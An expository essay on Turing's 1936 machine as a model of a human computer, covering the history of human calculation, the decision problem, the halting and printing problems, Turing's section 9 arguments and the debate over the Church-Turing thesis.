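# The Turing machine as a model of human calculation, and what follows for machines

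## Human computers, the decision problem and the Turing machine

A Turing machine is an abstract calculating device that the British mathematician Alan Turing defined in 1936. It has a finite number of internal states and a table of rules, and it reads and writes symbols one square at a time along an unlimited tape. Turing used it to address a question in logic, whether a routine procedure could tell if any given formula in a certain formal language has a proof. He showed that no Turing machine can do this for every formula, and he argued that his machines can do any calculation a person can do by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. Much of computer science is based on his definition. Historians and philosophers still disagree about whether he was defining the work of a person calculating, the powers of machines in general, or both.

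### Computing as an occupation

When Turing wrote, a "computer" was a person whose job was to calculate. The word mainly meant people until the middle of the twentieth century, according to the historian Lorraine Daston in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*. Computers worked for institutions that needed figures in bulk, at first astronomical observatories and later insurance companies, railways and statistical offices. In a lecture abstract on PSW Science's *The 2,132nd Meeting of the Society* (2001), David Alan Grier, who wrote a history of human computers, dates their first appearance to the return of Halley's comet in 1758. Daston finds that observatories in parts of Asia were already calculating on a massive scale in medieval times.

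The organisation of the work varied. Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, ran a network of paid computers who worked at home across Britain on the Nautical Almanac, the tables the navy used for navigation. Each computer calculated a whole month of lunar positions or tide predictions, following written "precepts" on pre-printed forms. These broke the calculation into steps and showed when to look up a value and in which of fourteen books of tables. A computer, an "anti-computer" and a "comparer" worked on each month's figures so that errors would be found.

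In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony began a project to calculate some 200,000 logarithms to at least fourteen decimal places, using the division of labor in Adam Smith's pin factory as his model. A few mathematicians chose the general formulas, seven or eight people trained in analysis put these into numerical form, and seventy or eighty workers who knew only elementary arithmetic did the adding and subtracting, all of it in duplicate. Prony remarked that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers of most limited intelligence. Charles Babbage, the designer of early calculating engines, concluded that a machine could replace the workers who did the arithmetic.

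Machines took a long time to replace human computers. In 1838 the seventeen-year-old Edwin Dunkin started at the Greenwich observatory with a large book of printed forms for calculating the position of Mercury, and on his first day he worked from eight in the morning until eight at night. By the 1930s the Nautical Almanac employed unmarried women to operate adding machines, but someone still had to plan every step. Its superintendent complained that he could once tell a single man to "Do the Moon Transit" and wait four or five months for the result, whereas the task now occupied six or seven people and required 100 to 120 sets of instructions. In the United States the Mathematical Tables Project still employed more than 300 human computers in 1940, and half of them used paper and pencil, as The Christian Science Monitor reported.

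Most of this work required more thought than Prony suggested. Daston describes the routine of Maskelyne's computers as "by no means mechanical", and she stresses how much attention and memory calculation still required after the machines arrived. The human computer in logic is therefore an idealised person who calculates by fixed rules with pencil and paper, uses no insight, makes no mistakes, and has as much time and paper as the task takes.

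### Effective methods

Logicians call a procedure that such a person could follow an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions:

1. The method consists of a finite number of exact instructions, each of them written with finitely many symbols.
2. If someone carries it out without error, it gives the desired result in a finite number of steps.
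3. A human being can carry it out, in practice or in principle, with no equipment except paper and pencil.
4. It calls for no insight, intuition or ingenuity on that person's part.

The truth-table test, for example, shows whether a formula of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", is a tautology, meaning that it is true no matter which of its parts are true. The formula "if p and q, then p" has two letters, each of which can be true or false, so the human computer writes a row for each of the four cases. In each row, a fixed rule gives the value of "p and q", and a second rule then gives the value of the whole formula. All four rows come out true, so the formula is a tautology; a single false row would have shown that it is not. The human computer doesn't need to know what p and q stand for. A formula with n letters needs 2ⁿ rows, so thirty letters take more than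 a billion, which is more than a person could finish. The method still counts as effective, because the definition puts no limit on time or paper.

These conditions are good enough to recognise an effective method when someone produces one. But they are not exact, because nobody has said what "no insight" means, and this inexactness became a problem in the 1930s.

### Hilbert's decision problem

First-order logic adds "all", "some" and relations between things to propositional logic, and it can express a great deal of mathematics. In 1928 the German mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would decide, in finitely many operations, whether any given formula of this logic is valid (true under every interpretation). They called this decision problem (*Entscheidungsproblem*) the main problem of mathematical logic. Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church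 asked instead for a way to decide whether a given formula is provable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* explains that this change does not affect the answer, because Kurt Gödel had already shown that every valid formula has a proof.

Finding a proof takes invention and some luck, so a mathematician who fails to find one does not know whether there is none or she missed it. A decision method would end that uncertainty. Heinrich Behmann, a member of Hilbert's group in Göttingen, spoke in 1921 of a "philosophers' stone" that would let mathematicians solve every problem put to them. Progress looked encouraging, since logicians already had methods for propositional logic, for formulas whose predicates each apply to a single thing, and for several other restricted classes of formula. But G. H. Hardy told an audience in Cambridge in 1928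 that he did not expect such a method to exist. John von Neumann thought the same, though he admitted that he had no idea how to prove it.

Von Neumann's difficulty arose because only a negative answer required a definition of an effective method. For a positive answer, someone only had to write down a method that works, and other logicians could check it and see that it was effective. A negative answer is a claim about every effective method, including those nobody has thought of, and repeated failures to find one that works cannot establish it. The definition had to cover all of them, since any method it left out might be the one Hilbert wanted. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges (2002), in *Turing*, writes that the question "demanded an unassailable definition" of what a method is. Turing learned of the problem from the lectures of the Cambridge mathematician Max Newman and set out to supply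 that definition.

### The machine

*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) defines the machine at the start. A tape divided into squares runs through the machine, and each square is either blank or carries one symbol from a finite list. At any moment the machine scans one square and is in one of finitely many states, which Turing called "m-configurations". It may then print or erase a symbol on that square, move one square left or right, and change state. A finite table specifies what the machine does for each combination of state and scanned symbol, and this table completely determines the machine.

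Current textbooks give a more abstract definition. *Turing Machines*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a machine as a finite set of states Q, a finite set of symbols Σ, a starting state, and a function δ: Q × Σ → Σ × {L, R} × Q, which takes the current state and symbol to a symbol to write, a move left or right, and a new state. The tape is endless and the number of steps is unlimited, so the definition doesn't exclude a calculation merely because it needs too much tape or time.

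Turing's first example prints 0 1 0 1 without end and has four states:

| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | blank | print 0, move right | c |
| c | blank | move right | e |
| e | blank | print 1, move right | f |
| f | blank | move right | b |

The machine starts in state b on a blank tape. It prints 0 on the first square, moves to the second and goes into state c. In c it prints nothing, moves to the third square and goes into e. There it prints 1, moves to the fourth square and goes into f. In f it prints nothing, moves to the fifth square and returns to b, and the cycle repeats. Every square it scans is blank, so its state alone determines what it does next. Turing left alternate squares free for rough notes, which a machine may erase, while the digits stay. With a point in front, the output is the binary fraction 0.010101…, or one third. Turing called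 a number computable if one of his machines can write out its digits in this way, and he showed that π, e and every real number that solves an algebraic equation are computable. The usual term today is Turing-computable, which also applies to any function whose values some Turing machine can produce.

Turing also described a universal machine, a single Turing machine that can imitate any other. To make this possible, he wrote tables as strings of letters. He coded the first state as DA, the second as DAA and so on, and he coded a blank as D, the digit 0 as DC and the digit 1 as DCC. The first row of the table above becomes DADDCRDAA, which means "in state one, on a blank square, print 0, move right and go into state two". Replacing each letter with a numeral turns the whole table into one number, which for this machine has 47 digits. The universal machine starts with the coded table of another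 machine on its tape. It then writes out the situations that the other machine would pass through, each with its tape contents, scanned square and state. To get from one situation to the next, it searches the coded table for the row that matches the latest state and symbol, copies the situation with the changes that the row prescribes, and prints any new digit. Its own table never changes. Modern computers likewise store their programs in memory along with the data.

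### What no Turing machine can decide

Once tables are strings of symbols, one machine can take another as its input, which raises the question of what a machine could determine about machines in general. The best-known result concerns halting. Turing machines as textbooks now define them have a state in which they stop, and some never reach it. Suppose a machine could decide, for any machine and any input, whether the computation eventually halts. Someone could then use it to build another machine, q. Given the code of a machine p, q first determines whether p halts when given its own code. If p halts, q loops forever; if p does not, q halts. If q is given its own code, it halts if and only if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so no machine can decide halting.

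Hamkins and Nenu (2024) show in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that Turing's 1936 paper does not contain this argument, or even the word "halt", although many textbooks credit the argument to it. Stephen Kleene printed the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis's 1958 book *Computability and Unsolvability* first presented the problem under the name "halting problem". Turing's own machines were meant to keep printing digits forever.

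Turing called a machine "circle-free" if it goes on printing digits for ever, and he proved that no machine can test whether a given machine has this property. Suppose one could. Then he could build a machine H that runs through the whole numbers in order and tests each one as the code of a machine. For the first number that passes, H imitates that machine as far as its first digit and prints the digit. For the second it prints the second digit, and so on. H never gets stuck, because every test ends and every machine that passes prints as many digits as H needs. So H is itself circle-free, and its own number must pass. Say it is the hundredth to pass. To find the hundredth digit of its output, H must then imitate itself as far as its hundredth digit, which requires the same imitation again, without end. H therefore never prints that digit, which contradicts its being circle-free, so the test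 cannot exist. Turing knew of a shorter proof but chose this one because the other might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong".

He then considered a simpler question, whether a given machine ever prints the symbol 0. If a machine could decide this, it could test a series of altered copies of any machine M: the first prints another mark in place of M's first 0, the second replaces M's first two 0s, and so on. M prints infinitely many 0s exactly when every copy still prints a 0. A second machine could check the copies one by one and print a 0 as soon as it found a copy that prints none. Deciding whether this second machine ever prints 0 would therefore decide whether M prints infinitely many 0s. The same procedure works for 1s, and the two together would determine whether M is circle-free, which no machine can do. Hamkins and Nenu point out that this printing problem is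 equivalent to the halting problem, since a solution to either would give a solution to the other, and for that reason they accept giving Turing qualified credit.

### The decision problem settled

Turing used the printing problem to show that no machine can decide whether a formula of first-order logic is provable. For any machine M, he showed how to write a first-order formula expressing that if the tape starts blank and every move follows M's table, then at some stage there is a 0 on some square. He then proved that this formula is provable if and only if M prints a 0 at some point. A machine that could decide provability could therefore decide whether any given machine ever prints a 0, which no machine can do.

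Turing proved that no Turing machine can solve the decision problem, but Hilbert had asked for an effective method. According to the Church-Turing thesis, every function that a human computer can calculate by an effective method is Turing-computable. Turing supported the thesis chiefly by analysing what a person does while calculating. Anyone who accepts it must conclude that no effective method solves the decision problem. Hilbert and Ackermann evidently accepted this conclusion, because the 1938 edition of their book dropped their statement that a computational treatment of logical formulas was to be expected.

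The converse of the thesis, that a human computer can calculate anything Turing-computable, is easy to establish. A machine's table is a finite list of exact instructions, and a person with a pencil could follow the four rows above without any insight. The thesis itself is harder to establish because it starts from the informal notion of what a human computer can calculate and claims that everything covered by that notion is Turing-computable.

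Church had reached the same negative answer a few months before Turing. He proposed two equivalent definitions of the functions of positive integers that people can effectively calculate. One was the lambda-definable functions, whose values come from repeated substitution in a formal notation, and the other was the recursive functions, whose values follow from systems of equations. Church and Kleene proved that these are the same class. When Turing learned of Church's work, he added an appendix, dated August 1936, outlining a proof that lambda-definability is also equivalent to computability by his machines. All three definitions therefore pick out the same functions, though how strongly this agreement supports the thesis is a separate question.

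Church's definitions and Turing's differ in meaning, though. Only Turing's refers to machines, and he introduced the machine by comparing it to "a man in the process of computing a real number". In his 1937 review of Turing's paper, Church instead started with machines, describing the computable sequences as those that a machine of finite size, with working parts of finite size, could write down. He then added that a human calculator with pencil, paper and instructions "can be regarded as a kind of Turing machine". Hodges takes this to show that Church assumed that all finitely defined machines fall within the limits of computability. He is arguing against the philosopher Jack Copeland, who holds that the thesis was never intended to apply to machines. Copeland's reason, given in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the thesis, is that it concerns computation, which in 1936 meant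 human computation.

On the human reading, the thesis sets a limit on what people can calculate by rule, and a device that works in some other way might conceivably exceed it. On the machine reading, Turing's analysis was also, or even mainly, about what machines can calculate, so the limit would hold for any machine anyone could build, and for the brain too if it is a machine. The question is which reading Turing's argument supports.

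## Turing's analysis of a person calculating

Turing waited until section 9 of "On Computable Numbers" to defend his definition against the objection that a person with pencil and paper might calculate a number that none of his machines can. He asked what processes a person can carry out in computing a number. He warned that every argument on this question is fundamentally an appeal to intuition, and therefore "rather unsatisfactory mathematically".

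Church defended his own definition with an argument that the philosopher Oron Shagrir sets out in *Effective Computation by Humans and Machines*. If people can effectively calculate a function, they can derive its values in some system of logic. Church took each step of such a derivation to be recursive, which would make the function recursive too. He gave no argument for this claim about the steps, which the philosopher Wilfried Sieg calls the "stumbling block". Turing analyzed the steps and tried to show that each one is simple enough for a machine.

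Turing offered three arguments. Argument I analyzes what a person does when calculating, and argument III is a variation on it that leaves out the person's mind. Argument II uses formal proofs in first-order logic.

### Squared paper and a finite alphabet

Turing started with a person writing symbols on paper divided into squares, like a child's arithmetic book. A child adding two numbers writes one below the other, using both dimensions of the page. Turing thought that people can always avoid using the second dimension, so he replaced the page with a single line of squares, the tape. He gave no argument for this except that he thought readers would agree, and later logicians have questioned the replacement.

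He then supposed that the human computer uses only finitely many different symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would differ so slightly that nobody could tell them apart. In a footnote he made this exact by treating a symbol as a patch of ink inside a square with sides one unit long. The distance between two symbols is the least work needed to turn one into the other by moving ink, where moving a unit area of ink a unit distance takes one unit of work, and there is an endless supply of ink at a point outside the square. With distances defined this way, the symbols form a conditionally compact space, which means that for any distance, however small, only finitely many symbols can all be at least that far from one another. A reader who needs some minimum difference to tell two symbols apart can therefore use only a finite alphabet.

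The restriction has little effect, because a sequence of symbols can always take the place of a single one. People already read 17 as one symbol although it has two digits, and they read whole words the same way. But they can do this only up to a certain length. Turing asked his readers to compare 9999999999999999 with 999999999999999. Nobody can tell at a glance whether these are the same number. Readers have to count the 9s to find that the first has sixteen and the second has fifteen.

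### How much a person sees, and where she looks next

The two long numerals also support the next premise, that the human computer can take in at most some fixed number B of squares at one moment. To see more, she has to look again. Turing gave B no value, and his argument would hold even if she could take in a thousand squares at a glance. The premise excludes only a person who could read a numeral of any length in one look.

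The distance her attention can move is similarly limited. She must be able to recognise new squares immediately, and Turing thought it reasonable to suppose that each new square lies within a fixed number of squares, L, of one she was just looking at.

Turing considered an apparent exception to the limit on how far a person can move in one step. A mathematician who reads "by Theorem 12" turns back several pages and finds it. If a single special symbol marks the square she wants, there can be only a finite number of such squares, and Turing could add them to the ones she is observing. If a sequence of symbols marks it, the length of the sequence matters. Theorem numbers in most papers stay below about 1000, and a reader can recognise one at a glance. In a very long paper, though, she might come across a reference to Theorem 157767733443477. To find the right theorem, she would have to compare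 the number in the reference with the number on the theorem figure by figure, perhaps ticking off the figures in pencil so as not to count any twice. The jump is then a long series of small steps, each within the limit.

Turing called this "a fundamental point". He added that if someone still believes a person can immediately recognise other squares, his argument is unaffected as long as one of his machines could find those squares by some process.

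### States of mind and single steps

The symbols in front of the human computer and what Turing called her "state of mind" together determine the operation she carries out next and the state of mind she is in afterwards.

Some rule-bound work leaves room for choice. A person searching for proofs, for example, can often apply any of several rules. Turing described "choice machines", which stop at such points and wait for an outside operator to decide. In a footnote, he explained how a fully determined machine can replace them. Suppose every choice is between two options, 0 and 1. A series of choices is then a string of binary digits, and writing a 1 in front turns it into a number. The choices 1, 0, 1 become 1101, which is 13 in decimal. The determined machine works through proof 1, proof 2 and so on, and so reaches every proof that the operator's choices could have led to.

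Turing also supposed that only finitely many states of mind need to be taken into account. As with symbols, he argued that if there were infinitely many, some would be "arbitrarily close" and the person would confuse them. He had justified his definitions near the start of the paper by saying that human memory is necessarily limited. Again he thought the restriction matters little, because a person can write down anything complicated they need to keep track of. The premise concerns only differences that affect the calculation. A clerk adding a column of figures may be bored or hungry, but if she would write the same digit either way, her state counts as the same. Gödel later objected to the premise that finitely many states are enough.

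Finally, Turing broke the work into operations so simple that it is hard to imagine dividing them further. A long multiplication consists of a great many of them. In each operation, the human computer either changes one symbol on a square she is observing or changes which squares she is observing, and in either case her state of mind may change as well. Changing several symbols counts as several operations.

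Turing justified the limits on symbols, squares seen at once and states of mind by what people can tell apart. But he presented the rule that only one symbol changes at a time as a convenience, since anyone who changes two symbols together could change them one after the other and get the same result.

### The intermediate machine

Turing could now describe a machine that does the human computer's work. It has one internal state for each of her states of mind. It scans up to B squares at once, as she does, and can move up to L squares in one operation. The symbols it scans and its current state determine what it does and which state comes next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the thesis calls this a "B-L-type" machine, to distinguish it from an ordinary Turing machine, which scans one square and moves one square at a time.

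It remains to show that an ordinary Turing machine can imitate this one. Turing said only that the two kinds "do not differ very essentially", and left the details to the reader. Suppose first that the B squares are next to each other. The ordinary machine reads them one at a time, and it has a different state for each combination of the other machine's state and the symbols read so far. Once it has read all B squares, its state determines the other machine's next operation. It then moves to the square that has to change and prints the new symbol, or it carries out a move of L squares as L moves of one square each.

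This takes many more states. With ten digits and a blank, there are 11 possible symbols for each square, so a view three squares wide can contain any of 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 sequences. But the number of sequences is always finite, because B and the alphabet are finite, and a Turing machine may have any finite number of states.

The observed squares may also lie far apart, as when a person keeps a finger on one line while reading another. The ordinary machine can then mark each observed square on the tape and move from mark to mark. Course notes from OpenDSA describe the same method for a machine with several reading heads on one tape, encoding the heads' positions on the tape and simulating their movements. The marks can go in the alternate squares that Turing usually leaves free for rough notes.

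### Adding 478 and 256

A clerk who adds 478 and 256 writes one number under the other and starts at the right. In the first column, 8 and 6 make 14, so she writes 4 and carries 1. In the next, 7 and 5 with the carried 1 make 13, so she writes 3 and carries 1. In the last, 4 and 2 with the carried 1 make 7, and the answer is 734. At each column she looks at two digits, and she only has to remember from earlier columns whether she is carrying a 1.

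To put this sum on a tape, interleave the digits of the two numbers, units first, and leave a blank square after each pair for the answer. The tape then has 8, 6, blank, 7, 5, blank, 4, 2, blank. An ordinary Turing machine scans only one of these squares at a time, so it needs states that stand for the intermediate results:

- There are 2 carry states, for a carry of 0 or 1.
- There are 11 partial sums, from 0 to 10, for the carry plus the digit from the first number.
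- There are 20 totals, from 0 to 19, for the partial sum plus the digit from the second number.

That makes 33 working states, and one more in which the machine stops. It starts in the state "carry 0" on the first square.

| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| carry 0 | 8 | move right | partial 8 |
| partial 8 | 6 | move right | total 14 |
| total 14 | blank | print 4, move right | carry 1 |
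| carry 1 | 7 | move right | partial 8 |
| partial 8 | 5 | move right | total 13 |
| total 13 | blank | print 3, move right | carry 1 |
| carry 1 | 4 | move right | partial 5 |
| partial 5 | 2 | move right | total 7 |
| total 7 | blank | print 7, move right | carry 0 |
| carry 0 | blank | none | stop |

The answer squares now have 4, 3 and 7 on them, which read from right to left give 734.

The clerk learned at school that 8 and 6 make 14. In the machine, this fact is a row of the table. There are 110 such rows, one for each combination of a partial sum and a digit. The state "partial 8" occurs twice in the calculation, once from 0 + 8 and once from 1 + 7. The state is the same in both cases, and the clerk doesn't need to distinguish them either, since the rest of the column comes out the same.

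The same 33 states are enough for numbers of any length. If one number is shorter, someone fills it out with 0s. If a carry remains at the end, the machine treats the next blank squares as 0s and prints a final 1. A person adding two numbers of a thousand digits needs much more paper than the clerk but no more states of mind. This is what Turing meant when he said that writing can take the place of complicated states.

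An intermediate machine that scans three squares at once and moves three squares at a time could do the sum with only the two carry states, much as the clerk does. When it scans 8, 6 and a blank with no carry, these determine both the digit to print, 4, and the next carry, 1. The ordinary machine has the other 31 states only because it scans one square at a time.

### Replacing the state of mind with a written note

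The weak point in argument I is the claim that a machine's internal state can stand in for a human state of mind. In a summary in French, Turing described the internal states as different arrangements of "levers, wheels, et cetera". A reader may well doubt that an arrangement of levers and wheels can match a person's state of mind.

In argument III Turing avoided the comparison. A human computer can always stop work, forget all about it, and come back later. To do so, she must leave a note of instructions, in some standard form, for continuing the work. Turing then imagined someone who does only one step at a sitting. Each note must contain instructions for carrying out one step and writing the next note. If she stops after adding the units column, her note might read "carry 1, go to the fourth square". She can then forget the sum, because the digits are on the tape and everything else she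 needs is in the note.

The note and the tape together now determine how far the calculation has got. Turing wrote the contents of the tape, a separating mark and then the note as one line of symbols, which he called the "state formula". Each state formula determines the next, and he assumed that a single axiom in first-order logic can express the rule for this. If so, a machine can write out the state formulas one after another, along with the digits of the number.

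A sceptic therefore has to accept different assumptions in arguments I and III. In argument I Turing assumed that only finitely many states of mind matter, which is a claim about psychology. In argument III he set no limit on the number of different notes, but assumed that one finite axiom covers how the human computer gets from each note to the next. Most of this assumption is already part of the definition of an effective method, which is a finite list of exact instructions. The definition doesn't settle whether first-order logic can express every such list, and Turing gave no argument here that it can.

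Another reply keeps states of mind in the analysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, it doesn't matter how remarkable a state of mind is, provided that only finitely many of them count. The human computer sees at most B squares, each with one of finitely many symbols, so she has only finitely many possible views. For each state of mind, someone could draw up a finite table that gives, for every possible view, the operation she would carry out and her next state. The machine needs only these tables, because nothing else in her mind affects what she writes.

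### What Turing proved and what he assumed

Argument I contains both a piece of mathematics and a claim about people, and Turing ran them together. Sieg separated them by restating the premises as general conditions on a person calculating. Shagrir gives the conditions in roughly this form:

- **Determinacy.** What the human computer can immediately recognise, including the instruction she is following, fixes her next step uniquely.
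- **Boundedness.** There is a fixed limit on how many configurations of symbols she can immediately recognise, and a fixed limit on how many states need to be taken into account.
- **Locality.** She changes only configurations that she can immediately recognise, and any new ones she looks at are within a bounded distance of those she was looking at before.

Sieg wrote "configurations" where Turing had "squares", so the conditions can also apply to someone who works on a sheet of paper or with a diagram.

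The mathematical part is the theorem that anyone who meets these conditions can compute only Turing-computable functions. The proof is the construction already described, in which the intermediate machine copies the human computer step by step and an ordinary machine imitates the intermediate one. Robin Gandy, a logician and former student of Turing's, said that Turing had "outlined a proof" of this theorem. The claim about people is that every human computer meets the conditions. The Church-Turing thesis follows from the two together, but not from either alone.

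A critic would need to find a mistake in the construction to refute the theorem, and to describe someone who follows fixed rules with pencil and paper, uses no insight, and yet breaks one of the conditions to refute the claim about people. Such a person would not be enough to refute the Church-Turing thesis. For example, a clerk who writes two digits at once, with a pencil in each hand, breaks Turing's rule of one symbol at a time, but she calculates nothing that a one-handed clerk could not. A counterexample to the thesis would have to break a condition and, as a result, calculate something that is not Turing-computable.

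The separation also bears on the dispute between the human and machine readings. The theorem applies to any person or machine that meets the conditions. But Turing justifies the conditions by what a person can see at a glance, recognise and keep apart in her mind. That gives no reason to think every machine meets them, and a parallel machine that changes any number of squares at once does not. Argument I therefore gives a limit for human computers and for machines that work within the same bounds, but a limit on all machines would need a further argument.

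### From a sheet of paper to a tape

Gandy thought that Turing had dealt with the move from paper to tape "much too briefly". He worried that a calculation that is local on paper may not be local on the tape. On a sheet of squared paper, each square is right next to the one below it. If you copy the sheet onto a tape row by row, those two squares end up a whole row apart. A fixed limit L would be enough for a sheet of fixed width, but a human computer may use as much paper as she likes, so her rows can be arbitrarily wide.

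Interleaving the digits solved this problem for the addition of two numbers, but no layout solves it for an unlimited sheet. From any square of the sheet, a person can reach 221 squares, counting the first, in up to ten moves, each to the square above, below, left or right. On a tape, up to ten jumps of at most ten squares each can reach only 201. If neighbours on the sheet were never more than ten squares apart on the tape, all 221 squares would have to fit into those 201 places, which is impossible. The same argument works for any limit L in place of ten, because up to L moves on the sheet reach 2L² + 2L + 1 squares, while up to L jumps of at most L squares each reach only 2L² + 1 on the tape.

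Gandy was right, then, that a tape cannot preserve the local character of work on paper step for step. However, Turing's conclusion doesn't require this. An ordinary machine may use many small steps to do what the person does in one, as it already does when it imitates the intermediate machine. Suppose the tape holds the rows of the sheet one after another, all the same length, with a marker between them, and the clerk looks from the fifth square of a row to the square below. To find that square, the machine ticks off the first square of the upper row, then goes to the next row and ticks off the first square there. It comes back for the second square, and so on. After the fifth pair of ticks, it is on the square it needs and can erase the ticks. If the calculation runs over the edge of the sheet, the machine makes more room by shifting the symbols along the tape.

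This is the same method as ticking off the figures of Theorem 157767733443477, and Turing's concession that other squares may count as immediately recognisable if his machines can find them covers it. On a wide sheet, a machine may need thousands of moves to match a person's single glance downward, but the definition of an effective method sets no limit on time. So people can always avoid the second dimension, as Turing said, if this means that they can get the same results without it, though less conveniently. Dershowitz and Dowek (2016), in *Universality in two dimensions*, recommend two-dimensional Turing machines because they are easier to follow, and think that schoolchildren could understand programs laid out on a grid.

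Gandy did not doubt the thesis itself. Shagrir notes that Gandy even regarded Turing's argument as a proof of it. Sieg and John Byrnes later dealt with the difficulty more generally. In *K-graph Machines* they extended Turing's machines and his argument from lines of symbols to graphs, which are networks of points joined by links. A sheet of squared paper is one such network, with each square linked to its neighbours.

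Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) raise a more general doubt in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*. They call the sweep of Turing's argument "overwhelming", but ask how certain it is that a string of symbols can encode every elaborate structure that people use in a calculation. Turing machines provide an exact definition of an effective operation on strings, and other logicians have defined machines that provide one for graphs. But turning a graph into a string belongs to neither domain, so Dershowitz and Gurevich argue that one has to appeal to intuition to say that it is effective.

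The doubt matters because an encoding can already contain the answer that the calculation was supposed to find. Suppose someone described Turing machines in a notation where the first mark shows whether the machine ever prints a 0. A machine could then solve the otherwise unsolvable printing problem by reading one square. But nobody could write descriptions in this notation by following rules, because choosing the first mark would require solving the problem. The encoding therefore has to be one that a person can produce by an effective method.

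The best reply is that a human computer can carry out the usual encodings herself. Given a drawing of points and lines, she can number the points and then list the pairs that have a line between them. This takes no more insight than adding two numbers, and she can go back from the list to the drawing just as easily. Any structure she works with has to be on paper as marks she can tell apart, and Turing's argument about patches of ink applies to these marks as much as to digits. Saying that she can do all this by rule is still an appeal to intuition, but Turing had said that any argument for his thesis would involve one. The doubt would become an objection to the thesis only if someone found a structure that a person can write down and work on by fixed rules but cannot copy out as a list by fixed rules. Dershowitz and Gurevich do not offer one. They accept the thesis but think it needs a better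 argument, and they try to derive it from axioms that allow any kind of structure from the start.

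## The evidence that Turing meant to model a human computer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Turing machine as an idealised model of a person calculating by an effective method. It is common to say that Turing "designed" the machine to model a human computer, but that phrase runs together four questions:

- Origin: what gave Turing the idea?
- Purpose: what did he need the machine for?
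- Justification: what reasons did he give for thinking that his machines can do everything he claimed for them?
- Scope: whom or what does his result limit?

The answers can differ, because Turing could have got the idea from a piece of office equipment and still have used it to represent a clerk. He could also have started from a clerk and reached a limit that holds for some machines too, since argument I applies to any machine that meets the boundedness and locality conditions.

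Justification is the easiest question to settle, because section 9 of "On Computable Numbers" argues from what a person can see at a glance, recognise and remember. Origin is the hardest, because Turing does not say how he came to the idea in the texts that historians usually cite for the human reading, and Newman, speaking some forty years later, thought he might have told his class that "a machine can do it". Most of the dispute is therefore about purpose and scope.

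### What Hilbert's problem required

Turing needed the machine to answer Hilbert's question, and Hilbert wanted a method that people could follow. Copeland argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia that Turing modelled his machines on a human computer for this reason, not because of "some deficiency of imagination". Behmann had explained in 1921 that the problem called only for "entirely mechanical calculation according to given instructions", by which he meant calculation that takes no thought. He added in parentheses that a machine might carry it out one day.

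Shagrir sharpens the argument by imagining a supermachine that can decide, for any first-order formula, whether it is valid, although no human could do so. He thinks logicians would not have counted such a machine as a solution to the decision problem.

Suppose a machine shows a green light if a formula is provable and a red light if it is not. After a green light, a person could check the answer by going through all possible proofs one by one until she found a proof of the formula. After a red light, she might have no way to check. The list of possible proofs is endless, so however far she got, a proof could still be further on. She could show in another way that some formulas have no proof, but if Turing was right, no effective method does this for all unprovable formulas. When she had no other way to check, her only reason to believe the red light would be her confidence in the machine.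 Such a machine would be an astonishing discovery in physics, and mathematicians would surely use it, but Hilbert had asked for a procedure that they could carry out themselves.

Besides the decision problem, logicians had another reason to care about what people can do by following rules. From Gottlob Frege to Hilbert, they tried to justify mathematical theorems by deriving them in formal systems, in which a fixed set of rules determines whether a series of formulas is a proof. Shagrir points out that such a derivation would be useless if humans could not follow the rules even in principle.

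Gödel's work led to the same need for a definition. In 1931 he proved that the main formal systems of the time leave some fairly simple statements about whole numbers undecided. He could not extend the result to every formal system because, as he explained in a draft from the late 1930s, there was no satisfactory definition of a mechanical procedure in 1931 (quoted in Szabó 2017, *Human and Machine Computation*). Before 1936, then, no one could rule out a complete system for arithmetic whose proofs people could check by an effective but non-recursive method. Gödel's theorem would not have applied to such a system. The Church-Turing thesis rules it out, because it implies that every effective method of checking proofs is recursive.

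The argument from purpose convincingly shows that Turing's definition had to include every method a human computer could follow, but it doesn't show that the definition covers only human methods. A proof that no machine of any kind can decide provability, and that a human computer can do nothing a machine cannot, would also have settled the decision problem. That proof would have been much harder because it required an argument about every possible machine, including kinds nobody had thought of, and Turing didn't need such an argument to answer Hilbert.

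### What Turing wrote from 1936 to 1951

In 1936 Turing introduced his machine by comparing it to a man computing a real number, and he described its parts in terms of that man's work. He called the tape "the analogue of paper". He wrote that the machine is "directly aware" only of the symbol it is scanning, that it can remember symbols it has "seen", and that it makes rough notes to "assist the memory". Turing himself put "directly aware", "seen" and "assist the memory" in quotation marks, presumably because they are literally true of a person and not of a machine.

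In section 9 the word "computer" always refers to a person, whom Turing calls "he". After listing the person's operations, Turing writes that we may now construct "a machine to do the work of this computer", which would make no sense if the computer were already a machine. When Turing stated his thesis that the computable numbers include every number that "would naturally be regarded as computable", his readers would also have understood him to mean computable by a person.

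These passages are good evidence of how Turing justified his thesis and of its scope as he stated it in 1936. They are much weaker evidence of how he came up with the machine. Someone who thought of the machine first, and only later noticed how well it matched a human clerk, could have written the same comparison to help readers understand the machine.

After the war Turing went to the National Physical Laboratory to design an electronic computer, the Automatic Computing Engine or ACE. He finished his design report by the end of 1945, and the laboratory's executive committee received it in March 1946 (Carpenter and Doran 2014). In the report Turing said that the problems the ACE could solve were among those that could be solved by "human clerical labour, working to fixed rules, and without understanding". He delimited these problems by the amount of paper and time the clerk would have. The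 clerk's abilities thus set a limit on the ACE, which could solve no problem that a clerk with enough paper and time could not. But the remark applies only to this design, which was based on his universal machine, and not to machines that work on other principles. In a 1947 lecture Turing still called people "computers", and he expected the ACE to do the work of about 10,000 of them.

In 1948 Turing wrote that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, if "subject to strict discipline", is "in effect a universal machine". He was using "universal" in its technical sense. A clerk who only knows how to add is like a Turing machine with one fixed table, while a clerk who will follow any list of instructions is like the universal machine. The rubber lets her erase symbols, as the machine can. However, Turing claims here only that a person can do whatever the universal machine can, not that a person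 can do no more. This claim is the easy converse of the Church-Turing thesis.

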